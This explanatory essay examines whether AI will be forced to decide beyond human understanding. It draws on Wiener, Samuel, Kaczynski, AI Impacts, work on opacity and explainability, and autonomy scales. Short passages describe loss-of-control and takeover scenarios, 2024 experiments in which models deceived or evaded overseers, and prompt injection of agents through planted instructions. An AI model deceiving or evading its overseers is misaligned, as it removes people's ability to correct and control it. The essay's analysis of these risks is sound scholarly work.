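# Whether AI systems will be forced to make decisions beyond human understanding

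## What is the argument that AI will have to decide for us?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already make decisions that people used to make, such as which posts a social network takes down. One argument holds that this transfer has to go much further because some decisions depend on more facts than any person can take in. According to this argument, people can neither make nor check such decisions, so they will have to leave them to machines. Critics answer that no amount of data forces anyone to delegate a decision, and that an AI system acts alone only where developers, customers, users or lawmakers let it. People were already arguing over a version of this question in 1960, about a machine that played checkers.

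The engineer Arthur Samuel wrote the checkers program at IBM. A photograph that accompanies Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows him playing against it in 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how such machines choose a move. The simplest kind assigns numerical weights to several factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, then scores every legal move and plays the highest. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights best fit the games that ended in wins, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. No player could have found one of those later moves the way the machine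 did, because nobody can recalculate the weights from a whole archive of games between turns.

Today's AI models take the same idea much further. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new text and images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers set up a network of simple processing units in layers instead of writing out instructions for the task. They feed the network a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (again called weights) whenever the model makes a mistake. In a model that handles images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though nobody programmed them to. The checkers machine learned only the weights for factors that people had picked, while a modern model learns the factors as well.

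Some models only produce an answer for someone else to act on, but an AI agent takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. It uses tools, creates files, does things on the web or hands work to other agents.

Engineers and regulators describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. One product may use both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm any action with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The European Commission's ethics guidelines,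 as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "in the loop" more weakly, as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle rather than a duty to approve every decision.

Other systems involve people only after a decision has been made. Online platforms use machines to judge posts on a large scale, and EU law brings in qualified staff only once the first decision has taken effect, as a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out. Having a person involved also does not guarantee that the person makes the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated.

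### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and wrote as automation was spreading fast. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Wiener disputed the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore change its course whenever they like.

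He conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but he worried about how long that would take. Machines work faster than people do, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, and their criticism of it may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant." He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react to the danger and stop.

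Learning makes the delay worse, because the designer no longer has a working knowledge of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because a person needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs.

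Wiener's examples cover very different lengths of time. One is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner's problem is delay, since nothing in the factory is hard to understand. Another example is nuclear war. Wiener expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. The time available for such decisions was shrinking anyway. Hong notes that a president who launched bombers had two or three hours to recall them, while a decision to launch missiles had to be made within minutes and could not be reversed.

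Wiener advised anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time to be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He did not claim that people must hand decisions over, but he gave the later argument a reason to doubt that people can check a machine in time for the check to matter.

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or lesser ones that follow from them by rules the programmer set. He also restated, almost word for word, the belief Wiener had set out to refute, that apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put into it.

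The two men were partly answering different questions. Samuel was talking about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener about whether anyone can follow its steps in time to intervene. The checkers program supports both points. Samuel had specified the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights, so in that sense everything did come from him. But he had not specified the weights themselves, and the program played well enough with them to beat him.

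Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines." He recommended delegating them but did not suggest that anyone has to. Nearly twenty years later, in a comment on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for "man's failings."

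### Kaczynski's drift

The best-known statement that people will have no choice but to let AI decide for them comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted Kaczynski's passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, naming its author only on the following page. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it there and quoted it at length in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly admitted to finding some merit in the reasoning.

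Kaczynski starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people can. As society and its problems grow more complex and machines grow more intelligent, he expects people to gradually let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. He rules out people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually, the decisions that keep the whole system running may become "so complex that human beings will be incapable of making them intelligently." By then the machines are in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

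The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "passive loss of control" for a similar scenario, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for important decisions, that they gradually lose control.

Kaczynski's reason differs from Wiener's. Wiener's operator could understand the machine given enough time, whereas Kaczynski's people could not make the decisions intelligently however long they took, and could no longer do without the machines. His passage is also more tentative than its reputation suggests. He says people "might" drift into this position, and he describes another future in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems.

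### The argument in steps

Put Wiener's point about checking together with Kaczynski's about complexity, add the volume of data that modern systems handle, and the result is an argument with four premises:

1. In some domains, the data that bear on a decision exceed human comprehension.
2. Somebody or something must still make decisions in those domains.
3. People can neither make those decisions nor check them.
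4. What people can neither make nor check, they must leave to the machine.

Therefore, AI will decide autonomously in those domains.

Premise 1 can mean that there is too much material for anyone to read, or that nobody could understand how the material fits together even after reading all of it. A million simple invoices, for example, are beyond a human reader only in the first sense.

Premise 2 rules out both waiting and going without. That is clearly right in some cases, such as when a patient needs treatment today, but in others people set the deadline themselves.

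Premise 3 combines two claims: that people cannot find the right answer themselves, and that they cannot tell whether the AI's answer was right. The first can be true without the second. Samuel could not have found his program's best moves, but he could see who had won the game. The premise holds in a domain only if people also lack that kind of check.

Premise 4 adds the claim that people must delegate because of what they are unable to do. The other premises only describe that inability and what the situation demands. It is possible to accept something very like the first three premises and reject the fourth. Casper and Mindermann, for example, write that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one. They recommend that people decide at points chosen according to how risky and how reversible an action is, and that developers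 relax the approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default."

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Autonomously" might mean only that the system's decisions take effect without a human reviewing them first, or it might mean that the system sets its own aims. None of the four premises is about aims.

### The argument from inferiority

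A related argument reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning comprehension. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024) begin with cars. Human drivers may soon be rare and at a disadvantage, and the same could happen wherever people now use judgment. They argue that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions, so people will probably hand over most decisions wherever competence matters. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody assigned to them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate the situation. They conclude that if AI makes most decisions, people will lose control of the future, and that a future outside human control will be bad by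 human values.

A person might understand every choice a self-driving car makes and still let it drive because it drives better. Grace and her co-authors also count being cheaper or faster as forms of superiority, so an AI need not think better than people for them to hand decisions over to it. They predict that people will probably do this, but don't claim that people could not do otherwise.

One of the passages that the page quotes in support is also about the difficulty of checking. In it, Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults will apply, and the child has no good way to tell from interviews, trial periods or references which of them mean well and which are just good at interviews.

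Grace and her co-authors also record the counterargument that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them, even software that makes many "decisions" in the course of carrying out their wishes. The checkers program is an example, since Samuel lost nothing to it but games. How well the comparison applies to future systems depends on whether they keep carrying out their owners' wishes, and on whether the owners could tell if they stopped. The checkers program could not test either point because it could only play checkers.

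### Three meanings of "forced"

People who say that AI will be "forced" to decide may have any of three situations in mind.

*Strict necessity* means that people could not keep the decision under any arrangement that achieves the task. The closest example in Wiener's article is the car about to hit the wall. If the time left is shorter than a human reaction, even a trained and willing driver can't brake soon enough. But the necessity holds only for that task at that speed, which someone chose earlier with plenty of time to think.

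*Competitive necessity* means that people could keep making the decision themselves, but those who do lose to those who hand it to AI. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argues that in a completely free market, superior robots would squeeze people out as North American mammals once squeezed out the marsupials of South America. Moravec adds that the market is not completely free, since governments tax and coerce, and that they could support human populations on the proceeds of robot labor, perhaps for a long while. This pressure therefore depends on the rules under which people compete, unlike the limits of human reaction time.

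With *plain choice*, people could bear the burden of keeping the decision, but they hand it over because the machine is cheaper, more convenient or better. Kaczynski's drift begins this way, with people letting machines decide simply because the results are good, and continues until they cannot take the decisions back. So the same delegation may be a choice when it happens and close to a necessity decades later, once the skills and the alternatives have gone.

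In all three cases, people are the ones being forced, if anyone is. The checkers machine chose its moves because Samuel built it to do so and switched it on, not because anyone forced it. An AI system "has to" decide only in the sense that somebody has given it a task and arranged for no person to settle the matter first. The exception would be the decisions that, in Grace's argument, AI systems take without anyone having allocated them, but there too people are the ones left without a choice. Whether AI will be forced to decide therefore depends first on what else a hospital, a company or an army could have done, and what it would have lost by doing that instead.

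## What puts a decision beyond human understanding?

People may have too much data to read, be unable to see how it fits together, or lack the time or expertise to make a decision. A remedy for one of these problems often does not help with the others.

The amount of data behind a decision can put it beyond human understanding. In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Müller (2025) gives the example of a General Electric wind turbine with 20 sensors, each of which produces 520 gigabytes a day. Any single reading is only a number, but nobody could read them all.

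Having too little time to intervene in a decision is different from being unable to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) cites high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell too fast for a human to step in. A trader might still understand every trade the next morning.

Even facts that fit on one page can be too much for a person to understand if they interact. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant can combine in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. Considering the facts one at a time doesn't help if the effect of one, such as a missed payment, depends on the other 99.

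A decision may also require expertise that only a specialist has. Training or hiring can fix that unless no human specialist is good enough, which worries people who write about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Hiring more staff would also help an organization get through more sensor readings, but it wouldn't let anyone react faster than a trading program.

### Which part people fail to understand

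People may not understand the data behind a decision, the process that turns the data into an answer, the answer itself, the reasons for it, or what will happen if someone acts on it. A person can understand some of these without the others.

An accountant who totals a million invoices by computer understands the addition but has not seen most of the invoices. A loan officer whose bank uses a neural network to approve mortgages can read the whole application but cannot follow the network's calculation.

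Sometimes the output itself is hard to understand. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined someone who knows everything about water molecules and has a computer that tracks each one in a glass. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and the person would not know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

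A person can understand a decision without knowing the reasons for it, as when a bank writes that "the system" has declined a credit card. Someone can also know the reasons without knowing how the system reached the decision. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) mentions a chess program that sacrifices its queen and shows that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player can follow those moves without any idea how the program found them.

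In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes a software update for an automated insulin delivery system. Engineers can read the changed code and confirm that it closes a security hole, but they may still not understand its consequences, such as how the device will behave when a sensor is noisy or the patient's glucose is low.

### A short rule and a large network

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a rule that has three weights. An applicant gets 4 points for each year in their current job and 2 for each bill paid on time in the past year, and loses 1 point for each percent of income that goes to debt. The lender approves anyone with at least 20 points. Someone who has been in their job for 3 years, paid 10 bills on time and puts 15% of their income toward debt scores 12 + 20 − 15 = 17, so the lender turns them down. One more year in the job would have raised their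 score to 21, enough for approval.

Anyone who can add understands that decision completely, including what would have changed it. But when the lender applies the rule to 10 million records, a clerk who spends 45 seconds on each would need about 14 years, working day and night, to check them all. Without a computer, the clerk cannot know how many people the rule approves, whether it rejects nearly everyone in one town, or which records contain typing errors. A random sample of 1,000 records would take about twelve and a half hours to check and would usually give the approval rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if a typing error affects just ten of the 10 million records, the sample has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one.

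A second lender has a single application and a network with 7 billion weights. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that the weights of such a network come to 56 billion bits, even if its developers store each one coarsely, in 8 bits. A person reading English nonstop at normal speed takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would also take 14 years. By then the clerk would have checked all of the first lender's decisions, but the reader of the weights would still not know why the network rejected this applicant. Doing the network's arithmetic by hand would take about 2,200 years, even if each weight took part in only one multiplication and each multiplication took ten seconds.

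The second lender's staff can still learn a good deal. They can read the application and spot a wrong income figure. They can also change one fact, such as the years in the job, and run the network again to see whether the answer changes. Changing each of 100 facts once takes 100 runs, and changing every pair takes 4,950 more. They can't try every combination, so an untried one could still produce an absurd answer, and they can't learn from the runs why the weights respond as they do.

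The first lender has more data than a person can read, but each of its decisions is easy to follow. The second lender's data fit on a page.

### Humphreys on opacity

Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* calls a process "epistemically opaque" if people cannot follow it all the way through. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this can happen because a computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs.

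In the later article, published in *Synthese* in 2009, Humphreys distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a knower X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that affect whether X is justified in believing the result. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

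Both definitions are relative to a knower, and the first is also relative to a time. As San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, a process that is opaque to someone today may become clear to them later, or may already be clear to someone else. The second definition has no time element because it depends on the knower's capacities rather than on what they have learned so far. It would stop applying only if those capacities changed.

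Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations. But he accepted that new mathematics might one day replace some of them with solutions that people can follow, which would remove the opacity. In such cases, people can't follow one method of reaching the answer but may be able to follow another.

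Neural networks add a difficulty besides speed. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later called their opacity "representational" because their internal features may not match any concept that people have words for. Someone could look at every number in a network and not know what the numbers stand for.

One unknown step is enough to make a process opaque in the weaker sense, so almost everything is opaque to almost everybody. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. Müller sorts cases by who does not know the reason for a decision. In *shallow* opacity, a bank that declines a customer's card could find out why but does not tell the customer. In *standard* opacity, the bank's analysts do not know why either. In *deep* opacity, the analysts could not find out however hard they tried.

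Only deep opacity comes close to supporting the argument for delegation. A bank can end shallow opacity by answering the customer who writes to ask for an explanation. It also has some control over the harder kinds because, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out, whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm. Even if nobody can explain the model, the bank can disclose the system's objective and what data its developers trained it on.

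### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that some decisions of advanced AI will be impossible to explain, even in principle. He defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* concerns the listener and means that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

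His example is a mortgage network that uses 100 facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all 100 along with the network's weights, which amounts to a copy of the network and is too large for the applicant to grasp or use. A short explanation would name the one or two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other facts contributed too, and the network might have decided differently without them.

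Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed version of the model and its data, some decisions will not have one. The counting is correct, but it shows only that incompressible cases exist, not that any particular mortgage decision or diagnosis is among them.

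In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that any function much simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on some inputs. If the outputs always matched, the function's short program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

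Suzuki and Wang also take into account how well the model performs. Leaving out some small terms, their theorem is:

−log Q(y | x) + length(e) ≥ C(y | x)

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x, so the first term is small when the model is good. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation e must be complete enough for a computer to recover the model's output probabilities from it. A short, faithful explanation of a good model could therefore serve as most of a short program for producing y from x. If no short program exists, either the model is poor or the explanation is long. They conclude that developers and regulators should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the use at hand.

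This theorem rules out nothing for a single loan decision. The output is yes or no, and a tiny program can produce either, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero. The theorem does constrain long outputs such as essays or images. Rao's result covers yes-or-no decisions, but it concerns explanations that have to hold for every possible applicant. Rao also shows that explanations of a model's behavior near one case can be much simpler and still accurate, as long as small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output.

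In his dilemma, Yampolskiy mistakenly treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. The second lender might tell an applicant that the network would have approved the loan if they had been in their job a year longer, with everything else the same. This explanation leaves out nearly all of the calculation, but it can be exactly true, and anyone able to run the network again can confirm it.

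However, it doesn't show that the network properly used the other facts. Yampolskiy warns that people who get used to accepting unexplained answers would not notice if the system began giving wrong or manipulative ones. The same is true of people who accept whichever two facts a lender chooses to mention. Whether people can test an answer they don't understand is a separate question, discussed later.

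### How much understanding is enough?

Yampolskiy concedes that people are black boxes too. Most cannot say how they recognize a face. In experiments, split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, made up explanations for things they had already done. He takes this as further evidence that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable. The comparison with people also makes unexplainability less alarming, since societies already let people who cannot fully explain themselves drive cars and sit on juries. Müller cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that critics hold machines to a double standard on explanation.

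Most scientific explanations would also fail Yampolskiy's test, because they leave out detail. A cook who says the water is boiling because it has reached 100 degrees leaves out the path of every molecule, which makes the explanation better. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a person needs to understand for a given purpose.

Prediction requires the least understanding. Müller describes how researchers and medical experts found patterns in premature babies' monitoring data that appeared before any symptoms of dangerous conditions. A nurse can act on a warning like this if past ones have usually been right, even if nobody knows why the pattern appears.

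To intervene, a person has to notice in time that something is wrong. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and leaves the person alone, without needing to know how the network made its mistake. But if the same system controlled a weapon that could fire by itself beyond its operators' communication range, nobody could stop it, even if the mistake was obvious on the screen.

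Durán and Formanek, whom Müller quotes, rewrote Humphreys's definition of opacity so that a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of its *justification*. Justifying a decision takes reasons, so under this definition a judge can justify a ruling without knowing any neuroscience. Müller adds that the people who use an AI have to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and that nobody should expect the AI to do the justifying.

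Someone who wants to contest a decision needs yet another kind of information. A rejected loan applicant, for example, has little use for the model's weights but needs to know which facts the lender used, whether those facts were right, and where to appeal.

### Understanding spread across an institution

Hospitals and ministries often work even though no one person understands everything they do. Humphreys accepts that scientists divide up long proofs and experiments so that nobody knows the whole, but thinks computer simulations are different. When people divide the work, somebody can follow each part, so the group together can follow all of it. A simulation may include steps that no one in the group has followed or could follow, and hiring more people does not help.

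Schliesser (2026) argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) worsen an old problem of opacity but don't create a new kind. On this view, governments have been managing opacity since the eighteenth century. A ruler cannot be everywhere, so the ruler appoints officials. Nobody can fully observe the officials' work either, so auditors and courts develop to oversee them.

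Schliesser worries most about how people will learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators use the flight recorders and wreckage to trace the cause. After an accident involving an LLM, they may find the output that did the damage but be unable to tell what in the model or its instructions led to it. One reader, D. S. Battistoli, objected that the comparison with government therefore fails, because a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials what they did, but no auditor can do that with an LLM. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out that future methods will make an LLM's internal steps easier to audit.

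Josiah Dykstra, a researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, assumes that nobody will fully understand AI agents that write and change software. He proposes that organizations aim for *accountable partial understanding* instead, and sets six conditions. The organization must state what its understanding covers and what it assumes. It must have evidence that people can inspect independently of the agent that made the claim, and it must make specific people or roles responsible. It must also record what remains unknown, give each person information they can act on, and keep all of this up to date as the system changes. For the insulin update, a developer would need to know what changed in the code and what the change assumes, while a patient would need to know how it affects them and how to challenge it.

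Dykstra also answers the objection that organizations have always relied on employees whose minds they cannot inspect. An employer can question and punish an employee who approved a bad change. Employees work at a pace reviewers can match, and they often admit when they are unsure. Nobody is responsible for an AI agent's approval unless someone has assigned that responsibility beforehand, and outsiders can steer the agent by planting instructions in the material it reads.

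None of this supplies the missing understanding. To test whether an organization meets the conditions, Dykstra suggests checking whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person, and timing how long the system takes to flag that a change has made earlier conclusions out of date. He lists measurement among the open problems, so nobody yet knows how much protection the scheme would give. If it works, a hospital could still refuse or reverse an update that no single member of its staff could explain from beginning to end.

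## What would it mean for an AI to decide autonomously?

Engineers call a vacuum cleaner autonomous if it navigates a room by itself. Philosophers usually keep the word for people who live by their own principles. Data beyond human understanding might give people a reason to build more systems that operate by themselves, without bringing AI any closer to living by its own principles.

Wood and Rebera also object to the word "decide", arguing that machines cannot decide, choose or act, and only execute processes in line with their programming or construction. That may be right about what goes on inside a machine, but someone whose application a program has rejected still wants to know whether any person had a say. For that purpose, a system decides a matter when its output determines what happens.

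Hiring is a useful test case because employers can choose how much of it to hand over to software. Suppose a company advertises for a sales representative and receives 4,000 applications.

### From fixed rules to self-government

A program has the least autonomy when it carries out a rule that someone has fixed in advance. For example, a program screening applicants for a job that involves driving might remove everyone without a driver's license. The person who wrote the rule has already decided every case, even if they didn't know how many people it would exclude.

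A program can also choose the means to an end that people give it. For example, a company can give hiring software the records of past employees and ask for the applicants likely to sell the most, and the software works out which details of a résumé to count and how heavily. Chess engines also choose their own means, as Samuel's checkers program did. An engine's moves can be far beyond its owner's understanding even though people set its aim.

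Either hiring program gains operational autonomy when its rejection emails go out before a person has looked at them. The program doesn't have to be sophisticated. The driver's license rule can reject applicants without review, while even the most sophisticated ranking may wait for a recruiter to act on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same point with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has less if it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

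Goal autonomy would mean that the software changed what the company was hiring for. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from Zeigler (1990). A system at level 1 achieves objectives that others set, at level 2 it also adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. Even an unbeatable chess engine can be at level 1. Adewumi and colleagues argue that no AI should operate at level 3 without responsible human oversight, and they cite experiments from 2024 as evidence that models already modify their goals. In most of those experiments, though, the researchers set the goal and the model chose only the means of reaching it, which, alarmingly, involved deceiving or evading its overseers.

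In practice, means and ends are hard to separate because people state their aims loosely. The instruction "Find people who will do well here" doesn't define doing well. If the software measures it by past performance ratings, it will look for people whom past managers would have rated highly, which may not be what the company wants. A developer probably picked that measure, perhaps without noticing that it was a choice. The company hasn't really set the goal in this case, even though the software hasn't adopted one of its own.

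Self-government in the philosophers' sense requires much more. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from three features that Margaret Boden proposed in 1996. An agent is more autonomous the more its own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior, the more those mechanisms arise from within rather than from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Machines can have all three features. A hiring model that learns from each year's recruits would score reasonably well on experience and poorly on reflection. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of evidence, which may require a self and perhaps consciousness.

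Sorting job applications doesn't require a machine with a life-plan, so Wheeler separates full autonomy from a milder kind, in which people give a system significant control over some domain, such as driving a car. Excess data could at most be a reason to give systems this milder kind of autonomy.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded the milder kind of autonomy since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied underwater vehicles that a person directs from a distance. The operator cannot steer every movement well from far away, so the vehicle's computer has to take some of the control, and a ten-level scale describes how much. The table follows the wording Sheridan later published with two colleagues and applies the scale to the sales job.

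| Level | What the computer does | What happens in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Recruiters read all 4,000 applications |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The software lists every eligible applicant |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows 20 names |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends one applicant |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the offer when the recruiter clicks "approve" |
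| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends the offer at 5 p.m. unless the recruiter stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The recruiter gets a copy of the offer |
| 8 | Acts and informs the person only if asked | The recruiter has to look the offer up |
| 9 | Acts and informs the person only if its program selects the case for reporting | The recruiter hears about unusual offers |
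| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The recruiter has no part in it |

A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. The two levels may differ only in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a recruiter is away at lunch, a level 6 system will send a job offer that a level 5 system would hold for approval.

But a single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The company might have software collect and score all the applications, leave the choice to a recruiter, and have software send the letters.

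Too much data makes the first two functions hard for people to perform. At three minutes each, 4,000 applications would take one recruiter 200 hours, or five working weeks. Once the software has cut them to 20, the recruiter can spend half an hour on each and finish in ten hours. The number of original applications no longer prevents a person from choosing. If the company wants software to choose and send the offer too, it needs another reason, such as speed, cost or evidence that the software chooses better. Those may be good reasons, but they would apply just as well if only 20 people had applied.

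Analysis that discards options makes part of the decision. The diagram shows the software only analyzing information about the applicants, but that analysis rejected the other 3,980 without the recruiter ever seeing their names.

Feng and colleagues grade an AI agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. In their example, the AI model, its tools and the computer it runs on stay the same at every level, and so does the request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. A user who is an *operator* plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes a report on demand. A *collaborator* edits a plan that the agent drafts, and they split the work. A *consultant* gives advice when the agent asks which literature to explore, and can pause the agent but not take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs something like a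 password or a sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

The same capable model could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues call autonomy a "deliberate design decision". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. In Feng's scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads, but the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and steps in only when a person calls on it.

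The survey also repeats a 2025 statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if it means agents that set their own aims, but it cannot be true of operational autonomy, since trading programs have long made trades before anyone could review them.

Feng and colleagues give a reason for building agents that leave the user only as an observer, and it is close to the argument from incomprehension. If information is so complex that it "evades user comprehension", a user who steps in may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They say this may be demonstrable in some scenarios. But a demonstration requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, so in those scenarios people could still check how well the agent does overall, even if they could not follow what it did.

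### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Acting is a separate step from working out what to do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this point most clearly in 2012. He argued that the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on how to make superintelligent AI safe, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A discussion post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the passage.

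Both kinds of program begin by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given data D. A tool then displays A in a form the user can follow, along with its likely results and some alternatives, while an agent carries A out. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can replace the instruction to execute A with an instruction to display it. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

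One reply Karnofsky considered was that a program has to collect data before it can score anything, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more if that would help. People could let the tool carry out particular steps without review once they had seen those steps work as intended. Another reply was that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He thought this called for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents, but did not show that AI could only work as an agent.

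Karnofsky's point defeats one version of the claim that AI must decide. However much data a calculation takes in, it ends in an output, and a programmer can send that output to a screen instead of a mail server. Readers of the post noticed that anyone who has a tool can also turn it into an agent. Developers have since done this with language models on a large scale, by writing software that carries out the commands a model produces. In the hiring case, a few lines of code would turn the ranking into 3,980 rejections. Competition may push companies to add those lines, as a later section discusses.

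A harder problem with the display is that the user has to be able to use what it shows. Karnofsky's tool has to summarize its calculation "in a user-friendly manner", but if the decision is beyond the user's understanding, it isn't obvious that showing it to them first achieves anything.

### When approval is nominal

A person who cannot judge a recommendation can only accept or reject it blindly. A human is still in the loop, but the approval is nominal and the system in fact decides. Some definitions of automation have long reflected this. A MITRE review of automation in aviation describes five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the middle level, the human must concur before anything happens, but the system is still the one that "decides and acts".

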